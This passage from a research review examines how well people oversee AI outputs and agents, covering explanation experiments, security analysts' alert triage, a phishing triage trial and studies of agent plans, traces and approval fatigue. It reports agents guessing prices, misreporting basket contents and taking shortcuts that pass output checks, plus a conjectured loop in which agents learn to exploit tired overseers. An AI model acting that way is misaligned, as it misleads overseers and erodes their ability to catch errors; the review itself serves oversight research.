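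Some of the model's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, it answered that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave figures that put the share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted the answer and 83.3% when it was consistent. Contradictions are easy to check because readers need only the text itself. But the researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the questions that produced them may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the right answers came with a contradiction, so we also can't tell from this experiment whether a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer. The paper suggests that software could find and highlight contradictions, though this would not help with the many wrong answers whose explanations are consistent.

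### Evidence for other answers

Cognitive forcing delays a recommendation, but the explanation that follows still supports only the AI's choice. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that this doesn't help people assess the alternatives. He proposes "evaluative AI", which offers evidence for and against the options instead of recommending one. For a bright spot on a scan, a tool might list the evidence for and against a bleed, a calcification and an imaging fault. The radiologist would have no recommendation to accept by default, but she would have more to read, and the tool could still mislead her by omitting evidence.

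Miller's argument is theoretical. Bansal's experiments included a related design, in which some people saw explanations for both possible verdicts on a review. They did not do significantly better than people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. But the AI still recommended a verdict, so this was not a full test of Miller's idea.

A second AI could criticise the first one's output. It might point out that a drug dose is ten times what the hospital's guideline recommends, which a doctor could confirm in seconds. If it only warned that the dose "may be unsafe", she would have to do all the checking herself.

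A critic can also raise false alarms. Suppose one reviews 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The overseer would have 1,140 flagged outputs to check instead of 10,000, but only 160 of them (14%) would be wrong. The critic would also miss 40 errors, and the overseer might assume those outputs were correct because the critic did not flag them. If both models learned from similar data, they may share blind spots. Fok and Weld's review includes two experiments in which people could question an AI interactively, and in both, people and AI together did better than either alone. These results are encouraging for designs that let people probe an answer, but neither experiment tested a separate critic.

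### Learning whether the AI was right

An overseer may get better at using explanations if she learns afterwards which outputs were wrong. She might notice, for instance, that the scan tool's flags near the edge of the skull are often false. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect by reanalysing the 74 studies in Vaccaro's 2024 meta-analysis. Participants were told the right answers as they went along in only 10 of those studies.

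The table gives standardised mean differences between people working with AI and the better of people alone and AI alone. A positive number means the combination did better.

| Experiments | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| AI gave explanations, with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| AI gave explanations, without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

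Among experiments with explanations, those with feedback did better by 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94), but feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. This suggests that explanations become useful when people can learn which ones to trust.

But the comparison is between different studies, none of which randomly assigned people to receive feedback. The results for feedback combined with explanations came from only four studies. One was Bansal's, where the choice of cases made it easier for people and AI together to beat either alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues repeated the analysis accounting for each of the factors Vaccaro had considered, and the effects kept the same direction. They still describe their findings as correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

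Quick feedback is also hard to provide in many jobs, including radiology, and an overseer whose tool is nearly always right will see few errors to learn from.

### Independent judgments and a tie-break

In a hybrid confirmation tree, one person and the AI assess a case independently, so people aren't asked to judge the AI's advice. If the two agree, the organisation accepts their answer. If they disagree, a second person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, for tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. It simulated the tree by pairing judgments that people had made without AI.

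The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (interval 3.73 to 5.27). It also did better than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three were on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers. The main drawback is that the method takes a second person's time, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a tie-break, depending on the dataset. However, the first person keeps practising the task without AI, which might reduce the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

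The tree cannot catch an error that the first person and the AI share. If both miss the same small bleed, they agree, and no second person looks at the scan. It can also uphold an AI error when the first person does notice it, because the second person may side with the AI. If each person is right with probability p, and everyone's errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

when the AI is right: p + (1 − p) × p

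when the AI is wrong: p × p

When p is 0.8, the tree is right 96% of the time if the AI is right, but only 64% of the time if the AI is wrong. A person working alone would be right 80% of the time in both cases.

The tree had the same weakness on the real data. Compared with ordinary advice, it was about 10 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, which suggests that people and AI often find the same cases difficult. A hospital might choose the tree if it wants more correct diagnoses overall, but might not if the radiologist's main job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

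### Training, workload and planted errors

Training could make checking easier by teaching overseers where a system tends to fail. Berger, Burton and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses helped people perform better with it in a control task. General practice seems less promising, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that it did not eliminate automation bias or complacency.

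Workload affects whether people have time to check. In the experiment on sources, people took about two minutes per question when they opened a source, so a target of one answer a minute would leave little time to open any. The overseers in Faas and colleagues' workshops also wanted a clear role, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. These may help people stay motivated, but the workshops did not measure whether they help people catch more errors.

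An organisation can measure its overseers' performance by planting outputs it knows are wrong. If a hospital plants 50 and a radiologist rejects 30, her hit rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. The hospital can also tell her immediately which ones she missed, which it can seldom do with real cases. It must remove the planted outputs before anyone acts on them, and they test only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. They also make errors more common than usual, which could lead her to reject more correct outputs. Ghosh and Vasconcelos used deliberate errors to measure performance, but did not test whether such errors make people more watchful.

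### Ranking the measures

This list ranks measures by the strength of the evidence that they help people catch more wrong outputs. It leaves out the hybrid confirmation tree, which caught fewer of the AI's errors than ordinary advice did, although there is good evidence that it improves accuracy.

1. **Making answers cheaper to check.** Controlled experiments support this for hard mazes, and the experiment on sources supports it for factual questions.
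2. **Cognitive forcing.** One controlled experiment found a clear fall in overreliance, at the cost of more caution about right answers. The later experiment with questions about plans found no significant benefit over asking none.
3. **Rewarding accuracy.** One controlled experiment found that it reduced overreliance, but only with mazes and small payments.
4. **Outcome feedback with explanations.** The difference is large but comes from comparing a few dissimilar studies.
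5. **Highlighting contradictions.** People rejected more wrong answers that contained them, but nobody in that experiment varied the contradictions or highlighted them.
6. **Training on a system's weaknesses.** The support is a single experiment on a control task.
7. **Stated uncertainty.** It could direct people's checking, but adding it to explanations made no significant difference in the one direct comparison.
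8. **Evaluative AI, AI critics, lighter workloads and planted errors.** The case for these rests mainly on reasoning about how people check, with little or no direct evidence that they catch more errors.

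## Do explanations help security analysts act on alerts?

Security analysts oversee software that monitors an organisation's computers for attacks and raises alerts. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they make answers easier to check. If they are right, explanations should help in security, because an alert can point to log entries that an analyst can look up. But much of the evidence is analysts' opinions about explanations. In an experiment with 167 analysts, those who saw an AI's verdicts and reasons missed more of the attacks that the AI had wrongly labelled harmless.

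These analysts use AI to guard computer systems. Guarding an AI system is a different job, which means looking for poisoned training data, inputs designed to make the system fail, and misuse by its own users. The jobs overlap when a detector uses machine learning, because attackers may target the detector, its explanations or the analyst who reads them. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners and found that few treated resistance to such attacks as a key factor in choosing a tool.

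### From alert to containment

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that monitors an organisation's network, often around the clock. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) gives an example log in which someone tries to connect remotely as the user "jsmith" from an outside address. Two attempts fail and a third succeeds, all within 44 seconds. Over the next two minutes, the log records transfers of 10 and 50 megabytes between that address and a machine inside the network. Software flags the larger transfer as suspicious.

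| Step | What happens | What the analyst needs to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software raises an alert about the transfer. | Which events set off the alert |
| Triage | A first-tier analyst closes the alert or escalates it. | Whether there is an innocent cause, such as an employee who mistyped a password while travelling |
| Investigation | A second-tier analyst compares logs from several systems and looks up the address in records of known attacks. | Whether someone stole the account, and which other machines they reached |
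| Containment | The team blocks the address, suspends the account or disconnects the machine. | Which of these would stop the attack, and what work it would interrupt |

A third tier of analysts searches for hidden threats and improves the detection rules.

Even this short log is ambiguous. Rastogi and colleagues treat the transfers as possible data theft, but the log lists the outside address as the source and the internal machine as the destination. The intruder may have been uploading tools instead. If so, the team would need to find out what is now running on that machine.

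An analyst who has worked out what happened may still be unable to stop it. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centers (SOCs). One interviewee, whose company monitors other firms' networks, said the team could notify customers but had no authority to shut down communications. The paper also recounts the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target, whose software detected the malware. Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Security staff had also turned off a function that could have deleted the malware automatically.

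### Alarms that are correct but harmless

The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi's paper is one interviewee's estimate of the share of alarms that are false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most false positives are what another interviewee called benign triggers. In these, the tool correctly detects what its rule describes, but the activity is legitimate or the organisation has decided to tolerate it. For example, a tool may raise an alarm for every outdated copy of Java at a company that has many. A false alarm in the strict sense has no security event behind it.

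Even when a tool accurately explains why it raised an alarm, analysts often need information from outside the tool to tell whether the trigger is benign. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company, then discovered that the customer had just bought that company. Another team saw a flood of unusual network messages and eventually learned that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them.

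Interviewees also complained about alarms that came with no usable reason. Some commercial products give a one-sentence description and keep their detection logic secret, and one analyst said he could not have high respect for such alarms. This suggests that missing explanations can cause underreliance, though the study recorded only what analysts said about ignoring alarms, not how often they ignored them. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools, so most of these complaints concern traditional security tools.

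The number of alerts limits how long analysts can spend on each. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from one SOC over four years, or about 79,000 a day. When real attacks are this rare among alerts, most escalations will be mistaken even if the analyst is careful, as with the radiologist's rejections of a mostly accurate tool. Even so, some analysts who serve outside customers told Alahmadi that they escalate anything suspicious because they fear fines or looking incompetent.

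### What practitioners say they want

Mink and colleagues asked their 18 interviewees about four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar examples, and highlights from the history of a file or address. For each kind, between 14 and 16 interviewees thought it would help. These are stated preferences, mostly about examples the interviewer described, and the researchers did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

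Ten participants said they would use explanations to check whether the model was working correctly, and nine to understand the attack. Nobody said they would use confidence scores to understand an attack, but some would use them to decide which alerts to investigate by hand. Several also wanted something that the four kinds of explanation do not provide, such as a timeline of related events or advice on which addresses to block.

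Participants also saw risks in this. An analyst might dismiss a real attack because of a wrong explanation. One participant thought general explanations were fairly safe but recommended actions were riskier, since a wrong action could make things worse. Another said his SOC already had approved playbooks for responding to each kind of event, and a tool's advice might conflict with them.

The practitioners were more concerned with how well a tool worked than with explanations. Most saw effectiveness as a key obstacle to adopting machine learning, and false positives as the worst weakness of such tools. They did not always find hand-written rules easier to understand than machine learning, especially complicated rules written by somebody else.

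### Feature scores and event sequences

Suppose a model flags a log entry that records a failed password for the invalid user "admin" from an address. Rastogi and colleagues describe how SHAP, a feature attribution method, would give high scores to "invalid user", "admin" and the address. The analyst can already see all three in the entry. The scores show her what influenced the model, but not whether someone has tried to log in to other machines from the same address or whether she should block it.

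Rastogi and colleagues propose an explanation that would say more. It would report that the address had tried to log in to several machines, that "admin" is not a valid account on this one, and that the pattern matches a known campaign. Other kinds of context can also suggest what to do:

- An event sequence shows how far an intruder has got, and therefore which machines to isolate.
- A matched technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, suggests where else to look for traces.
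- A comparable past case shows what the cause was and which response worked. One of Mink's participants wanted cases from roughly the last 90 to 120 days, because attackers' campaigns change.

But a fluent account of an attack can be wrong. One of Rastogi's examples turns three log entries into a story in which an intruder gets in by guessing passwords, takes over the administrator account and possibly sends data out. The entries show one failed login and no successful one, so they do not establish how the intruder got in. The story also matches the events to an ATT&CK technique for the Windows command shell, although the programs in the log belong to Unix systems. An analyst could catch both mistakes by checking the log, but would probably miss them if she read only the story.

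*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, identifies similar obstacles. Explanations often come in formats that do not match the concepts analysts use, connect poorly to their other tools, and slow down live investigations. The survey favours counterfactual explanations because they suggest what to investigate. For example, an analyst who learns that a login from a company laptop would not have triggered the alert can check who owns the device. This is a reasonable argument for testing counterfactual explanations, but it does not show that they help analysts.

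### Testing the explanation methods

Some researchers test whether an explanation matches the model, without involving analysts. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explanation methods on models that detect malware or find software vulnerabilities. It judged the methods on criteria including accuracy, completeness, efficiency and robustness, and found significant differences between them. A security operations center therefore cannot assume that any popular method will suit its detector.

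A common way to test an explanation's accuracy is to remove the features it ranks highest and check whether the model's output changes. If removing the supposedly decisive instruction from a file leaves the malware score the same, the explanation was probably inaccurate. Efficiency matters because there are so many alerts. A method that took ten seconds per alert would need about 219 hours of computing to explain one day's alerts at the SOC that Yang studied.

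Researchers have also built explanation methods specifically for security. *SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security, cites several, including LEMNA for security models in general and DeepAID for anomaly detection models. Even when a method explains a model faithfully, an analyst may not know what to do in response.

### Studies of working analysts

Analysts can make the right decision without knowing the reason for it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 full-time analysts reviewed six cases based on real alarms from their own SOC. They decided whether each alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words. Their decisions were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence reflected how accurate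 an analyst's explanations were.

Guessing would have produced about half of the right decisions, so a correct decision is weak evidence that the analyst understood the alarm. An analyst who closes a harmless alarm for the wrong reason may later close a real one that looks similar. The study shows that analysts need better information, but it tested their own explanations, so it doesn't show that an AI's explanations would provide that information.

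Analysts also differ greatly in how readily they escalate alerts. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three analysts triaged the same unranked queue and escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of the alerts, with agreement no better than chance. Speed may be part of the reason. The study's four analysts made 13,798 decisions in two sessions each, and if the sessions lasted the stated 45 minutes, they averaged less than two seconds per decision. The study tested ways of ranking alerts, not explanations, but such large differences between analysts make an explanation's effect hard to detect in a small experiment.

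*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared written rationales, displays of confidence, counterfactual explanations and mixtures of these in a controlled study with security practitioners. The style of explanation significantly affected accuracy, mental workload and how well people's trust matched the system's reliability. This is a reason to choose the style carefully, but it does not show that any style is better than an alert with no explanation.

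Rastogi and colleagues based most of their conclusions on a survey of 248 analysts and interviews with 24. Participants said they would accept AI outputs even from a less accurate system if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The researchers see this as support for better explanations, but it could also be a sign of overreliance. Their paper also describes a pilot in which analysts triaged 10 alerts with either basic explanations or ones adapted to their role. Adapted explanations reduced the average time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes and reported workload by 18%. The paper does not report the number of participants or how many alerts they judged correctly, so the analysts may have become faster by checking less.

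### Microsoft's phishing trial

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported by employees as possible phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files). Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave 167 professional analysts a queue of 25 emails each. The 52 people in the control group had no AI. Another 56 had queues that began with the emails the AI considered malicious. They saw the AI's verdict on each email, could open a file with its reason, and knew roughly how often its verdicts were right. The remaining 59 had the emails in the same order but did not know an AI was involved.

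The AI made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two in each queue by giving one malicious email a "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email a "malicious" verdict. For the malicious email, he borrowed a reason from a similar harmless one and made sure it didn't obviously conflict with the malicious email. The table shows how often analysts' decisions differed from the AI's verdicts, which the control group never saw.

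| AI's verdict | Analysts with verdicts and reasons disagreed | Control group disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", wrong | 54% | 83% |
| "Not malicious", right | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 46% | 52% |
| "Malicious", right | 12% | 18% |

Analysts with the AI's help missed 46% of the attacks that it had called harmless, compared with 17% in the control group. They also made fewer mistakes on emails that really were harmless. When the AI's verdict was "not malicious", the error rates give a d′ (a measure of how well analysts told malicious emails from harmless ones) of about 1.2 with the AI's help and 1.3 without it. The AI therefore seems to have made analysts less willing to call an email malicious, without making them better at telling which emails were malicious. When the AI's verdict was "malicious", the differences between the groups were not significant.

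The trial cannot show how much the reasons contributed, because everyone who received verdicts could also read the reasons. Some analysts may never have opened the file containing them. The planted reasons were designed to be plausible, whereas a real mistake might come with a reason that contradicts the email. Position in the queue may also have mattered, since the wrongly cleared email always came after the first five. Comparing these results with those of the 59 people who saw the emails in the same order but without verdicts would help to separate these effects, but Bono does not report that group's error rates.

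Microsoft's product normally closes emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts see only the rest. Bono calculates that analysts working this way would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group if the AI made no errors, and about three times as many in his most pessimistic scenario. Between 78% and 87% of the gain came from prioritising and shortening the queue, and the rest came from analysts knowing about the AI and seeing its verdicts and reasons.

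He also argues that there is little point in having analysts check the emails that the AI has cleared, because they mostly agree with it. Skipping this check saves time, but analysts do catch some of the AI's mistakes. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 200 are malicious, and the AI misses 40. At the rates in the trial, analysts would catch about 22 of the 40 if they saw the AI's verdicts and about 33 if they judged the emails independently. If the software automatically closed every email the AI cleared, nobody would catch any of the 40. A SOC could keep some of the benefit by having analysts check a random sample of closed emails without seeing the AI's verdict.

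Bono concludes that the gains in speed did not reduce protection. When he allowed for AI errors, the arrangement found 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. The difference was not statistically significant after he adjusted for analysts' experience, but a trial of this size could easily miss a modest loss of protection.

### Warnings that give a reason

People who receive phishing emails also have to judge warnings, usually with less training than an analyst. *APOLLO* (2024) tested warnings in which a language model explains why an email looks dangerous. Users rated these slightly more understandable and interesting than the warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Edge, and rated them well above a human-written explanation.

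One of the four warnings wrongly flagged a legitimate email and gave a credible but false explanation. It received the lowest trust score, which the researchers take as a sign that the explanation helped users realise the warning might be wrong. This is encouraging, but it does not show that users would have ignored the warning, and other differences between the emails could explain the low score.

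The study measured users' opinions of the warnings, not whether they clicked. An experiment on clicking would need to include legitimate emails with mistaken warnings. If all the emails were phishing, an explanation that scared people away from every link would look like a success.

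## Can people supervise AI agents through plans, action traces and approval requests?

A security analyst can accept or reject an AI's verdict on an email before anyone acts on it. But an AI agent takes a series of actions, and it may have changed files or spent money before anyone looks. To help people supervise agents, developers let them review the agent's plan, approve some of its actions and read its action trace.

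### Checking before, during and after

Suppose a parent asks an agent to buy annual passes or day tickets to an aquarium, whichever would be cheaper for four family visits. The agent's language model turns this goal into a plan, which the agent carries out in a web browser.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the parent can check |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Plans to look up both prices, multiply the day tickets by four, compare the totals and buy | Whether the plan covers both children and uses the aquarium's own website |
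| During | Opens pages, fills in forms and puts the passes in a basket | Whether the basket is right, before she approves the payment |
| After | Reports what it bought and how much she saved | Whether the prices and ages were right, and whether she can still cancel |

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls these practices steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. Steering includes setting limits, such as a maximum price, and giving guidance, such as the children's ages. All three are harder with an agent than with a scan tool because the parent delegates judgment as well as action. The agent decides which website to trust and what to do if it cannot find a price. Passi and Singh call the difference between what a person asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap".

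They observed this gap in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved in a video when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory averages each fly's speeds and then averages across the flies. The agent's final figures fell within the margin the researchers allowed, so it would have passed if they had checked only the output. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the average, but on another video the same shortcut could pick an unusually fast fly and give a wrong answer.

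The audit found a fault that was invisible in the result, but such audits can take a long time. Passi and Singh mention a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading the messages at 240 words a minute would take a person half an hour, which is probably longer than looking up the answer.

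### Reviewing the plan

A plan is much shorter than an action trace, and people seem to engage with plans. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of these rejections presumably reflect a user's preferences rather than a fault in the plan.

Taking part in planning may still not teach people when to trust an agent. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied people who used agents as daily assistants and found that involving users in planning does not support appropriate trust, according to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). One possible reason is that the agent writes its plan before it meets any obstacles. The parent could approve a sensible plan for comparing prices, and the agent could then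 fail to find the price for a child and guess it. Experienced developers nevertheless treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

People can close some of the gap by giving more detailed instructions. The biologists debated whether to give the agent only the goal and the data, or to add intermediate steps and helper code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short instructions but cost more to run with the detailed ones. Someone who has to spell out every step also loses much of the benefit of delegating. Plan review therefore seems best suited to correcting the goal and setting limits, and the parent still needs another way to find out what the agent did.

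### Three studies of action traces

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew about agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, using the agent's existing displays. They could edit its plan, take over the browser, and read a trace that combined descriptions of its actions with screenshots. In the table, an attempt counts as wrong if the person and the agent together ended with a wrong result.

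| Task | Wrong attempts | Example of what went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the basket held two. |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the recipes in the appetiser section. |
| Work out a family's saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. |

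The agent estimated the youth price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them went on to get the correct answer. Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. One saw that the agent was not on the official website but trusted it anyway.

The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A "citation" display described the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example, that the family lived outside Washington State. Participants judged answers the agent had already produced. They could also say they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks.

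| Display | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took longest. Each display came with its own tasks, however, so the specification may simply have had easier ones.

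For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Participants could click on a requirement to go to the relevant step and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or left it unsettled. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the redesigned one. Half of the answers were wrong.

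| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each trace. They were slightly more accurate with the redesigned trace only because they rejected no right answers with it, compared with two with the ordinary trace. They also found errors faster with the redesigned trace, but were more confident when they missed one.

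Researchers can use samples this small to identify the kinds of mistakes people make and how they justify them, but not to measure how common the mistakes are. If 10 of 12 attempts fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 52% to 98%. The researchers had also chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors. In the third study, the interval for speed includes zero and the interval for confidence barely excludes it. The confidence comparison also covers only wrong answers, which may have come from different people and different questions for each trace.

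The studies may also overstate how well the redesign works. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand, and software that generated them would make its own mistakes. Many participants checked answers by redoing the task in a browser, but several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the second study, participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's steps seemed logical or resembled what they would have done. A person can quickly compare the steps with her own approach without opening any screenshots. But many of the agent's errors were in how it carried out a step rather than in its choice of steps. A flowchart box labelled "look up the youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it. This may be why participants caught the fewest errors with the flowchart.

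The mere presence of evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. The redesigned trace showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. An agent's stated reasons may also differ from what drove its actions, which would make a reasonable account even weaker evidence.

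Participants felt lost when the specification separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them, so leaving out the process does not solve the problem. But they praised the list of assumptions and the entries for information the agent had failed to find. An entry such as "youth price not found, estimated" gives the parent something specific to look up, which she would probably miss if she only asked whether the overall process made sense.

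### Approval requests and fatigue

Many agents pause to ask for permission before certain actions. People can receive so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. Most requests are harmless, and reading each one takes time from the user's own work, so clicking "approve" soon becomes a habit.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Its earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 995, or 99.5%. A reviewer who approved all five dangerous requests but rejected 30 harmless ones would have a lower approval rate, 97%.

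Researchers can measure how carelessly people approve requests only if they know which requests are dangerous. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was measuring carelessness. If they approved the command, nothing dangerous ran.

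143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. An automated screen, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, a decline consistent with approval fatigue.

The test probably understates how careful people are with their own work. The testers had less reason to read each request because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also designed the test, sells the product and benefits if customers interrupt the agent less often. It did not report how many harmless requests the testers or the screen rejected in this test, only the share of dangerous commands they caught. Even so, real users could catch three times the testers' 13.6% and still miss most dangerous commands.

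Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Another limitation is that a language model did the grading.

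Users also bypass approval requests that annoy them, and so lose the protection. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Showing permissions and lasting changes

An agent can complete a task correctly and still leave behind changes the user never asked for. Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and change files on a user's computer. Users extend it with add-ons called skills. Twelve participants recognised that skills could be risky but had no concrete idea what a skill could do. Some thought a skill might be only a set of instructions, but skills can also run code. Participants also doubted that uninstalling the agent would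 remove everything it had added.

Peng and Li designed a prototype called AgentTrace, which divides the record of a finished task into five views:

- The timeline lists the agent's steps in order.
- The resource map lists the files, network addresses, passwords and other things that the agent touched.
- The permission history records the tool and account behind each action, and whether the user approved it.
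- The provenance view links each action to what prompted it, such as the user's request or an instruction on a web page.
- The summary of lasting changes lists what remains, such as installed software, altered settings or a program still running in the background.

Twelve other people inspected three invented cases, each both with AgentTrace and with an ordinary summary and simplified log. In one case, a user had asked an agent to get a programming project running. The agent succeeded, but it also edited a settings file that affects the user's later work. With AgentTrace, participants answered 84.7% of factual questions correctly, compared with 61.3% without it, and identified on average 3.8 of 5 risky actions instead of 2.1.

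These gains are much larger than those from the redesigned Magentic-UI trace, probably because the questions were easier to answer from a record. A reader can tell from a list of changes whether an agent edited a settings file, but not whether an aquarium pass saves a family $100. The views also matched the kinds of risk that Peng and Li had put into the cases, and the score did not count harmless actions that participants wrongly called risky. Participants were also more confident in judging safety (5.4 out of 7, compared with 3.1), but the study does not show whether they would be as confident with an incomplete record.

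The prototype is a mock-up based on prepared records. A working version would need software that logs changes independently of the agent, since an agent that lists its own changes could leave some out. With a reliable log, this seems the most promising use of a trace for ordinary users, because they could find an unwanted change without understanding the agent's reasoning.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

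Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people become less able to supervise agents the longer they do it. Supervising an agent requires attention, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing. The paper argues that heavy use of automation weakens all three, and that current agents make this worse by producing more text than people can read and by repeatedly asking for approval.

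The best evidence is for loss of attention. Anthropic's test found that people missed dangerous commands more often as approval requests accumulated. The test covered only single sessions, so it does not show whether people's attention recovers after a break.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker and comes mostly from other kinds of AI. The paper cites the Polish colonoscopy study, but that study's result has other possible explanations, and the Norwegian trial did not clearly support it. The paper also cites early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. Neither finding shows that a programmer who supervises agents for a year becomes worse at finding their mistakes. Nobody seems to have followed such overseers over time.

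The paper's most worrying claim is a conjecture about training, which it presents as a potential feedback loop:

1. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well.
2. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and uses it to train or evaluate the agent.
3. The agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.
4. Overseers approve these summaries with even less scrutiny.

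Each step is plausible, and research has found that people prefer models that flatter them. But the paper cites no experiment in which an agent changed in this way because its overseers were tired. The loop also depends on developers using approvals to measure quality without checking whether those approvals are reliable. They could check by planting known errors in agents' work and comparing how often people approve the faulty and sound versions.

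The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan is still running. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it does not show that people cannot adapt.

### Fewer checks, in better places

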